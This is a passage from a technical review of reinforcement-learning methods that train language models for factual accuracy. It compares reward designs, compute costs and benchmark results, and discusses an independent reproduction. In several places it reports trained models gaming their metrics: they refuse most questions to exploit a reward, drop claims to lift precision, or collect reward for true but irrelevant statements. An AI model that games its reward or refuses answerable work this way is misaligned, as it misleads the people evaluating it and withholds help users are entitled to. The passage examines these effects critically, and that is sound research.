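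The early part of this argument is sound for all-or-nothing rewards, since a group without an error-free answer gives GRPO no training signal. But on the financial questions, 34.6% of Qwen3-8B's test answers were already error-free before training, which puts the square root at 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5. Some questions were surely much harder than this average, and BALTO could have gained an advantage on those. The theorem also doesn't cover GRPO-D, whose reward can differ between two faulty answers.

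The claim about late training is much less convincing. At $p = 0.99$, a faulty answer would get an advantage of about −9.9, but only one answer in a hundred is faulty, and by the formula above the average gradient still goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1. In practice, GRPO computes advantages within a small group. One faulty answer among eight gets −2.65 however good the policy is, so the infinite penalty can't occur.

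### Learning from totals alone

Theoretical work on mathematical reasoning makes a similar comparison between *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on a finished answer, and *process supervision*, which gives feedback on every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that outcome supervision need not require much more data than process supervision.

Their method infers the step rewards from the totals. Suppose that true sentences earn +1 and false ones −1, but the trainer sees only the total for each of three short biographies:

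| Sentences in the biography | Total |
|---|---|
| Physics prize in 1903; chemistry prize in 1921 | 0 |
| Physics prize in 1903; death in 1934 | 2 |
| Chemistry prize in 1921; death in 1934 | 0 |

The only sentence rewards that fit all three totals are −1 for the chemistry sentence and +1 for each of the others. Jia and colleagues do the same on a large scale, using least squares to fit a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

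They prove that the error this adds to a policy's estimated reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of scored answers, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C$ measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step and how often that step appears in the data. The result needs several assumptions:

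- a fixed policy produced the answers independently of one another;
- each total is the exact sum of the step rewards;
- the true step-reward function is one of the candidates;
- the data cover the steps that the new policy will take, so $C$ is not too large.

Earlier analyses generally required data covering whole answers, which can be exponentially harder than covering single steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between step-level and whole-answer supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from missing information in the total rewards. The toxicity experiment fits that conclusion because its two versions had equivalent total rewards.

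The result is less reassuring for language models. In the biography example, the same sentences recur in different combinations. But if each token is a step and the state is all the text so far, the last step contains the whole answer, so covering every step becomes as hard as covering every answer. Jia and colleagues point this out when they apply their analysis to DPO. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio for that answer is about 130. For a 300-token answer, it is over two million. The bound still holds, but ratios this large make it too loose to be of much use.

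The polynomial increase in data can also be large. With the factor $H^{3/2}$, keeping the same bound for $H$ steps requires $H^3$ times as much data as for one step, or 64 times as much for four steps and 8,000 times for 20. These worst-case figures don't measure the advantage of process supervision, because methods with step rewards also need more data for longer answers. Fitting a sum of sentence verdicts to an all-or-nothing reward would not recover the verdicts, because that reward is not their sum.

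The theorem also concerns a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO and PPO collect new answers as they learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies that setting and reports that, in some problems, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from per-step feedback. It also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards under a different coverage condition, and a simpler version for problems where each action has a predictable effect, as adding a token does. So the theory is consistent with dense rewards having either a large benefit or a negligible one.

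Jia and colleagues analyse another way to get step rewards from outcomes, in which a policy finishes the answer many times from each point. The average final score after a step, minus the average before it, estimates that step's advantage. They prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the expected final score after each step, without the subtraction, can lead to a worse one. However, the estimates take a lot of computation. With eight continuations after each of the first three sentences, a four-sentence biography would need 24 extra partial answers, and a verifier would have to check all of them.

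### Who pays for claim checking

Much of the interest in outcome supervision comes from the price of step labels, which in mathematics often meant paying people to grade every line. Factuality training usually has a different cost structure. To calculate the share of true claims in an answer, a verifier must first judge each claim, so a whole-response reward like GRPO-D's already pays for the verdicts that a dense reward would use. The extra cost of the dense method is whatever it adds to that:

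| Method | Extra work compared with its whole-response counterpart |
|---|---|
| Sentence rewards for toxicity | one scorer call per sentence instead of one per text |
| Fine-grained question answering | three small reward models instead of one; about 1% more training time |
| BALTO | copying out the wrong words in the same verifier call; an estimated 1% more time per step |
| FARCA | matching facts to their tokens, and a second verifier pass for every fact |

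The 1% that Wu and colleagues report for question answering is about nine minutes of a 15-hour run on two GPUs. It is so low because each classifier scores all the segments of an answer in one pass. The source passages are already in the prompt, so the system doesn't have to extract claims or search for evidence. The researchers still list the extra computing time and GPU memory as a major limitation of their framework.

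In the BALTO paper, Li and colleagues timed their evaluator on 15 samples, with and without the request to copy out the wrong words. The request added 0.12 seconds per sample, or 3%. Since computing rewards took about 32% of each training step, they estimate that the request makes the whole step about 1% longer. Fifteen samples are very few, but even an increase several times larger would add little to training time.

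Claim checking takes up nearly a third of a BALTO training step. Each step therefore lasts about 1.5 times as long as one with a whole-response reward that takes almost no time to compute. To finish sooner than such a method, BALTO would have to reach the same faithfulness in about two-thirds of the steps. To finish sooner than GRPO-D, it would need only about 1% fewer steps. Merging the claim verdicts into one number saves almost no time, so a faster reward requires simpler checking, such as having a judge read the complete answer once, as Chen and colleagues did for their binary reward.

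FARCA costs more because Xie and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract the facts from each sentence, then run the verifier twice on every fact. The three-sentence Curie biography, with its eight claims, would take three GPT-4o requests and 16 verifier passes. Six rollouts of that size for one question would take 18 requests and 96 passes. Going through the 2,000 factual questions in FARCA's training set once produces 12,000 reasoning texts to check.

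Half of the verifier passes measure how much each verdict depends on its evidence, which is unrelated to assigning rewards to smaller parts of a response. A whole-response reward could use the same information, as the answer-level part of FARCA's reward does. The verifier is fairly small, so the GPT-4o requests may well cost more than the second verifier pass, but a whole-response method that extracted claims in the same way would need those requests too.

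## How much error each kind of reward removes

An ablation of RLFH comes closest to showing the effect of finer reward placement when the feedback stays the same. RLFH normally puts a reward at the end of each statement. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that puts the feedback at the end of each sentence, and one that combines it into a single number for the whole response. They trained all three versions on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The table gives average FActScores over 256 HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from SQuADv2 (another dataset based on Wikipedia) and a set of biographies.

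| Reward given per | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Response | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Average factual precision rises with each step towards finer rewards, for both models. The gain from the whole-response reward was 43% of the gain from the statement-level reward with Qwen and 17% with Llama. The differences between these two rewards are modest, at 1.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama, but the statement-level reward did better on each of the three question sets.

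FactTune, a DPO method that ranks complete answers by FActScore, reached 0.645 with the same Llama model, and the whole-response version did about as well. So online training had almost no advantage over DPO here until it used finer-grained rewards.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims

A higher FActScore can come from fewer false claims, more true ones, or less of both. The average numbers of claims on HotpotQA differ a good deal between the two models:

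| Reward given per | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.13 | 4.80 | 4.57 | 2.44 |
| Response | 8.09 | 4.31 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| Sentence | 7.88 | 4.18 | 5.27 | 2.22 |
| Statement | 7.30 | 3.66 | 6.23 | 2.10 |

Training Qwen with statement-level rewards cut its wrong claims by 24%, but also cut its correct claims by 20%. Most of the reduction in errors therefore came from making fewer claims. The share of claims that were correct rose only from 65.5% to 66.6%.

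Llama's answers became longer with statement rewards, and contained 36% more correct claims and 14% fewer wrong claims than before training. Compared with the whole-response version, its answers contained more correct claims (6.23 against 3.61) but also more wrong ones (2.10 against 1.39). Someone who mainly wants few errors might prefer the whole-response version, even though its FActScore is lower.

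Refusals complicate the biographies in a similar way, because FActScore leaves them out:

| Reward given per | Qwen, answered | Qwen, FActScore | Llama, answered | Llama, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.1% | 0.467 | 84.1% | 0.487 |
| Response | 65.4% | 0.493 | 87.9% | 0.516 |
| Sentence | 63.7% | 0.506 | 92.3% | 0.520 |
| Statement | 59.3% | 0.523 | 79.1% | 0.558 |

A model can raise this score by refusing to write about the people it knows least about. Llama scored 3.8 points higher with statement rewards than with sentence rewards, but it answered 79% of the requests instead of 92%. If refusals counted as zero, Llama would score 0.454 with response rewards, 0.480 with sentence rewards and 0.441 with statement rewards, and the untrained Qwen model would score higher than all its trained versions. Counting refusals as zero is too harsh, since refusing is usually better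 than inventing a biography, but the ranking depends on how the score treats refusals.

### What else differed between the RLFH versions

Wen and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which probably put the whole-response version at a disadvantage. Their $\lambda$ was 0.95 per token, so very little of a reward at the end of a long answer reaches the early text directly. Wu and colleagues used 0.99 for the single reward in their toxicity experiment.

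The paper also doesn't specify how the response version combines the feedback. If it adds up the rewards, all three versions have the same total. If it averages them, the objective changes too, and so does the policy's incentive to write longer or shorter responses.

Even the feedback differed slightly between versions, because the policy in RLFH judges its own answers and training changed each version's policy differently.

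The final scores came from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than those that judged answers during training. A policy is therefore less likely to have scored well only by exploiting its training judge's mistakes, although the Qwen policy and the test judge belong to the same model family. On answers that people had also checked, Qwen2.5-72B's average scores were 4 points too high for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. These errors are larger than most of the differences between the RLFH versions, but errors common to all versions of one model would cancel when those versions are compared.

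The paper gives one result per version, without repeated runs. Sampling error alone could be about as large as the smaller gaps. If FActScores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 256 questions has a standard error of about 0.019, which is larger than the 0.012 gap between Qwen's statement and response versions on HotpotQA. The statement version won all six comparisons, which is some evidence in its favor. But three of those wins come from one trained Qwen policy and three from one trained Llama policy, so a lucky training run could affect three results at once. Each run took less than an hour and a half on 16 GPUs, so repeating them would have been feasible.

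### BALTO against the share of supported claims

Li and colleagues used the same verifier's verdicts to train BALTO, FSPO and two whole-response baselines, GRPO-B (all or nothing) and GRPO-D (the share of claims that pass). The table shows the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim:

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO-B | GRPO-D | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
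| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 59.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 | 97.8 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 88.7 |

BALTO scores highest on faithfulness in every row. Its lead over GRPO-D ranges from 0.8 to 11.0 points and averages 5.4. But in four of the six rows, GRPO-D achieves 89% to 99% of BALTO's improvement over the untrained model. On the financial questions with Qwen3-8B, for instance, GRPO-D raises faithfulness by 57.1 points and BALTO by 57.9.

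BALTO's largest leads, 11.0 and 10.5 points, come from the two rows in which GRPO-D did worse than the cruder GRPO-B. This is odd, because GRPO-D can distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with many. The cause may be a poor training run or settings that didn't suit the smaller model. BALTO leads the better of the two whole-response rewards in each row by 0.8 to 6.7 points, and by 3.2 on average.

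These leads matter more when few errors are left. On RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 8.0% of its answers after GRPO-D training and in 1.6% after BALTO training, a fivefold difference. On the financial questions, the rates were 8.3% and 7.5%.

BALTO also beat GRPO-D with Llama-3.1-8B, by 5.4 points on RAGTruth and 6.4 on FinLLM-Eval, which makes it less likely that the result depends on something specific to the Qwen3 models.

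### Why FSPO lost to one reward per answer

FSPO credits individual claims, but with Qwen3-8B it scored far below GRPO-D on RAGTruth (73.1% against 92.0%) and FinLLM-Eval (59.4% against 91.7%). Both methods used the same verdicts and overall reward, so apart from variation between runs, the gap must come from how they handled the advantages.

FSPO's sign flip usually gives more positive credit than negative. Its results on these two tests resemble those of BALTO with a fixed credit of 1 for every supported token:

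| Training of Qwen3-8B | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO with fixed credit of 1 | 72.2% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| GRPO-D | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |

Under both methods that gave generous positive credit, most answers made at least as many claims as the untrained model's, but many errors remained. Too much positive credit could therefore plausibly explain some of FSPO's poor faithfulness, but not all of it, because FSPO scored 94.8% on ConFiQA, where the fixed credit scored only 76.3%.

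FSPO's claim-level rewards were much worse at reducing faulty answers than a single reward for the whole response. However, FSPO keeps more information than GRPO-D, and its Q-Score on the financial questions is slightly higher (48.7 against 46.9).

### Shorter answers and Qwen3-4B

BALTO's answers were more informative than GRPO-D's in four of the six settings, so its lead over GRPO-D does not generally come from cutting more claims. The exceptions are Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, where BALTO scored 71.1% and GRPO-D 73.8%, and Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, where BALTO scored 42.1% and GRPO-D 43.6%.

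Compared with the untrained model, however, much of the improvement in faithfulness came with a loss of content. Qwen3-4B illustrates this best:

| Q-Score of Qwen3-4B | Untrained | GRPO-B | GRPO-D | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 62.2 | 19.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 19.1 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 |

On both datasets, the untrained model has a higher Q-Score than every trained version. The Q-Score favours the untrained model, but the conclusion doesn't depend on multiplying faithfulness by informativeness. Before training, 57.1% of the financial answers were faithful and contained as many claims as the original. After BALTO training, at most 42.1% can meet both conditions, because only 42.1% contain as many claims as the original.

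Some of the shorter answers may have lost only false claims, since the length condition counts false claims too. Counting supported claims, as the RLFH experiment did, would show how much true information training removed.

### Checks outside the shared verifier

The same verifier supplied the training rewards for all four methods and judged their test answers. This keeps the comparison between methods fairly even, but it could exaggerate how much they all improve on the untrained model. It could also favour BALTO, which trains on the exact words the verifier flags.

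There are some checks that don't use the verifier. On ConFiQA, Li and colleagues matched each answer against the answer in the supplied passage and the real-world answer that the passage contradicts. Their accuracy score is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{P_c - P_o + 100}{2},$$

where $P_c$ is the percentage of responses that match the passage's answer and $P_o$ the percentage that match the real-world answer. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 70.6 before training, 74.4 with GRPO-D and 80.2 with BALTO, which supports BALTO's lead.

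For Qwen3-4B, the results of the same check are hard to reconcile with the verifier's. BALTO raised faithfulness from 80.3% to 99.0%, but accuracy only from 36.8 to 38.6. By the formula, an accuracy of 38.6 means that responses matched the real-world answer 22.8 percentage points more often than the passage's answer, yet the verifier rated almost all of them faithful to the passage. Part of the gap may arise because answers that mention both don't count towards $P_c$ and because simple text matching makes mistakes. Even so, a faithfulness score of 99% evidently doesn't mean the model gives the passage's answer 99% of the time.

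BALTO also did best on MT-RAG, a test of document-based conversation. Li and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in the same order, with human reference answers. The untrained model scored 23.6, FSPO 25.2, GRPO-D 26.3 and BALTO 28.4. Word overlap is only loosely related to factual accuracy, but ROUGE-L doesn't use the verifier that provided the training rewards.

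Another language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judged the answers' general quality. It chose GRPO-D's answers over BALTO's in 37.2% of comparisons on each of the two document-based tests with Qwen3-8B, and in 35.2% on RAGTruth with Qwen3-4B. On the financial questions with Qwen3-4B, it chose GRPO-D's answers in 57.7% of comparisons, even though BALTO's were 10.5 points more faithful. The judge could declare a tie, and the published formula appears to count ties against GRPO-D, so the three lower figures don't necessarily mean that BALTO won more than 60% of the time.

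As with RLFH, each setting has one result. An epoch of training took about half an hour on 16 GPUs, so repeated runs would have been practical. They would be most useful for checking the leads of 0.8 and 0.9 points over GRPO-D, and whether GRPO-D's weak results with Qwen3-4B were due to chance.

### FARCA and a reward for the final answer

The tests of FARCA use short questions, which limits one way of cheating: a model can't improve its score much by trimming details from a one-line answer. Xie and colleagues trained two models with about three billion parameters each on 2,000 factual questions and 8,523 mathematics problems. Their comparison has four other training methods:

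- GRPO, rewarded only for the final answer and its format, with no fact-checking of the reasoning;
- KnowRL, which adds one factual score for the complete reasoning text;
- FSPO, which adjusts advantages for each reasoning step;
- FaithRL, which also works on whole steps and discourages those that the evidence doesn't support.

The table gives the average over four hallucination tests (SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA):

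| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.94 | 13.45 |
| GRPO | 23.21 | 18.03 |
| KnowRL | 22.66 | 17.95 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 |
| FaithRL | 23.61 | 18.36 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 |

FARCA had the highest score on every test with both models. It beat GRPO by an average of 2.1 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Yet GRPO, which does not check the reasoning, achieved 71% of FARCA's gain with Qwen and 64% with Llama.

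Adding factual rewards to GRPO made the average slightly worse in KnowRL and considerably worse in FSPO. Xie and colleagues attribute this to true and false facts sharing credit. That explanation fits KnowRL, which uses a single score, but FSPO divides credit more finely and did worse. FSPO did worse than whole-response rewards in experiments by two separate research groups, which used different models and verifiers. Neither group had developed FSPO, and both may have tuned their own method more carefully, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

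The comparison with GRPO also changes more than the placement of rewards, because FARCA uses information about the truth of each fact and GRPO doesn't. A fairer control would include FARCA's factual score in the answer's total reward and give every token the same advantage. The published ablations don't include this control. The closest one, which spreads the verdicts over whole sentences, averaged 24.40 with Qwen, keeping more than half of FARCA's lead over GRPO.

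The mathematics results are a reason for caution about FARCA's factual gains. FARCA checked facts only in the factual questions and used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems. But on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.2% after FARCA training, compared with 53.2% after GRPO on the same data and 54.8% after GRPO on mathematics alone. All three ablated versions of FARCA also scored at least 61%. Better factual reasoning could conceivably help with mathematics, but a ten-point gain is much larger than the gain on the factual tests. Some other difference between the FARCA and GRPO runs might have raised the mathematics score, and it could have raised the factual scores too.

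The differences on single tests are close to what chance could produce. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen scored 42.6% with GRPO and 45.4% with FARCA, a difference of 23 questions. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points for two independent samples of that size, but it is smaller here because both policies answered the same questions. FARCA's wins in all eight comparisons are better evidence than any single win, although they again come from only one training run per model.

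GPT-4o extracted the facts during FARCA's training and judged the answers in the tests, but the training rewards came from HHEM-2.1's judgments. The overlap between training and testing is therefore less direct than in the BALTO experiment. The effect of refusals is harder to assess because the paper gives no refusal rates. A policy that refuses some questions might appear more truthful than one that attempts them all.

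### Rebuilding five published methods

RLFH, BALTO and FARCA all outperformed the alternatives in their developers' own experiments. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five other factuality methods. Of these five, only FactAlign trains on labels for individual sentences. FactGRPO and KnowRL use one reward per output, and FLAME ranks complete answers for DPO. FAITH, a PPO method for short questions, bases its reward partly on an estimate of whether the model has the knowledge to answer.

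They first rebuilt each method in something close to its original setting:

| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, lead over ordinary DPO in biography FActScore | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, change in $F_1@100$ after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
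| FAITH, average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

None of the five reproduced in full. Some of the gaps have ordinary explanations. FLAME did not release its code, and the FactAlign run left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in. The original paper also found a small loss without that data. The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the published number of training steps.

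KnowRL's improvement reproduced in a test of its released model on 500 questions, but only because the trained model refused more questions. The starting model declined 10.2% of them and answered nine correctly, while the trained model declined 93.0% and answered two correctly. The published accuracy measure excludes refusals, so accuracy rose from 2.00% (nine of 449) to 5.71% (two of 35).

The reward itself encourages this. A correct answer earns +2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal +1, so an attempt with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of

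$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

This is below the reward for refusing whenever $p$ is less than two-thirds. In four of five training runs with the same reward, the policy ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. The fifth run, which used the paper's learning rate and preliminary supervised training, hardly refused at all during training.

On 190 prompts, FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its base model and 6% more supported ones, while the total number of claims barely changed. By this measure, the model did reduce error, and shorter answers don't explain the reduction. But it was trained with both sentence labels and whole-answer labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the sentence labels alone.

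### The same model and tests for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and ran the same tests on the resulting models. They used VeriScore to check the claims in biographies and in answers to Alpaca-Fact, a collection of factual instructions, and GPT-4o to grade the short answers.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
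|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model, whose biographies contained 15.6 unsupported claims on average. The average was 15.4 with FactAlign, which uses sentence labels, and 15.3 with FactGRPO, which uses a single reward for each response.

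FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it typically wrote only a few words when asked for one. Its supervised training data consist of short answers to quiz questions. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no checkable claim, and the scoring gives such answers a precision of zero. Excluding them would raise its precision there from 10.1% to 78.1%.

FactGRPO had the only other statistically significant gain. With irrelevant claims removed, its $F_1@K$ on biographies was 34.2, compared with 32.5 for the untrained model. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues changed $K$ from 20 to 23.

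For the four methods with a separate supervised stage, they also tested the models after that stage but before any factuality reward or preference training. The later training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and $F_1$ on long answers by less than three points, and none of the differences were significant. FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA was already present after supervised training, when accuracy was 23.6%. The reward therefore had little effect on the model in these runs, whichever part of the response it was applied to.

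This makes the reproduction a weak test of reward placement. FactAlign and FactGRPO also differ in their data, training algorithms and objectives, so even a clear difference between their results would have had several possible causes. Some of the training was also too light to expect much effect. Each method trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, whereas FactGRPO's developers had updated all the weights. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700. The study had only one run per method on the common benchmark and didn't include RLFH, BALTO or FARCA. The results give good reason to doubt that published gains carry over easily to new settings, but they don't contradict the gains reported for those three methods.

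### How far the scoring moves the results

The reproduction also measured how much the scores change when the answers stay the same:

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search | precision falls by about 20 points for methods with long answers |
| Leave out irrelevant claims | precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
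| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 on biographies | the untrained model's $F_1@K$ falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge of short answers | up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

Most of these effects are larger than the differences between training methods. They distort a comparison less when all the models are scored the same way, because a stricter rule lowers every score. But a shared rule can still mislead if it affects some models more than others. When the verifier used web search as evidence, FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision on biographies than the untrained model. Both had higher precision than the untrained model when it used Wikipedia articles, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. Whether FactGRPO reduced errors in biographies therefore depends on which evidence the verifier used.

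Wikipedia confirmed only two-fifths of the claims that web search had confirmed. The rest may be details missing from the person's Wikipedia article, or web results about someone else with the same name. Training a policy against one source can make it favor facts found in that source, which appears as greater accuracy on a test that uses the same source. RLFH used Wikipedia for its training rewards and tested with FActScore, which also uses Wikipedia, so part of its gain could come from this effect. BALTO's experiments largely avoid this problem because each question comes with the documents that the answer should follow.

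Irrelevant claims affect FactGRPO in particular because they can raise its reward. In an early run without the relevance term, Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of a humorist named Shaolin. The model said it had no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. This answer scored 0.84 out of 1 on the precision term. Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference in their short training run. The term could add at most 0.1 to the reward, too little to offset a page of true statements about the wrong subject. Rewarding sentences only for being true would have the same weakness, since each sentence about the temple is true.

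Scoring the same model twice can also give different results. Amatya and colleagues rated one model's answers to 64 prompts twice, and the $F_1@100$ scores differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. The RLFH ablation used a different metric and more questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But 1.5 points is nearly the whole difference between response and statement rewards for Qwen in that ablation, and about twice BALTO's smallest lead over GRPO-D. To separate such a difference from scoring noise, researchers would need to rate both models' answers to the same prompts in one session, as Amatya and colleagues did for FactAlign's released model. They would also need to repeat the training.
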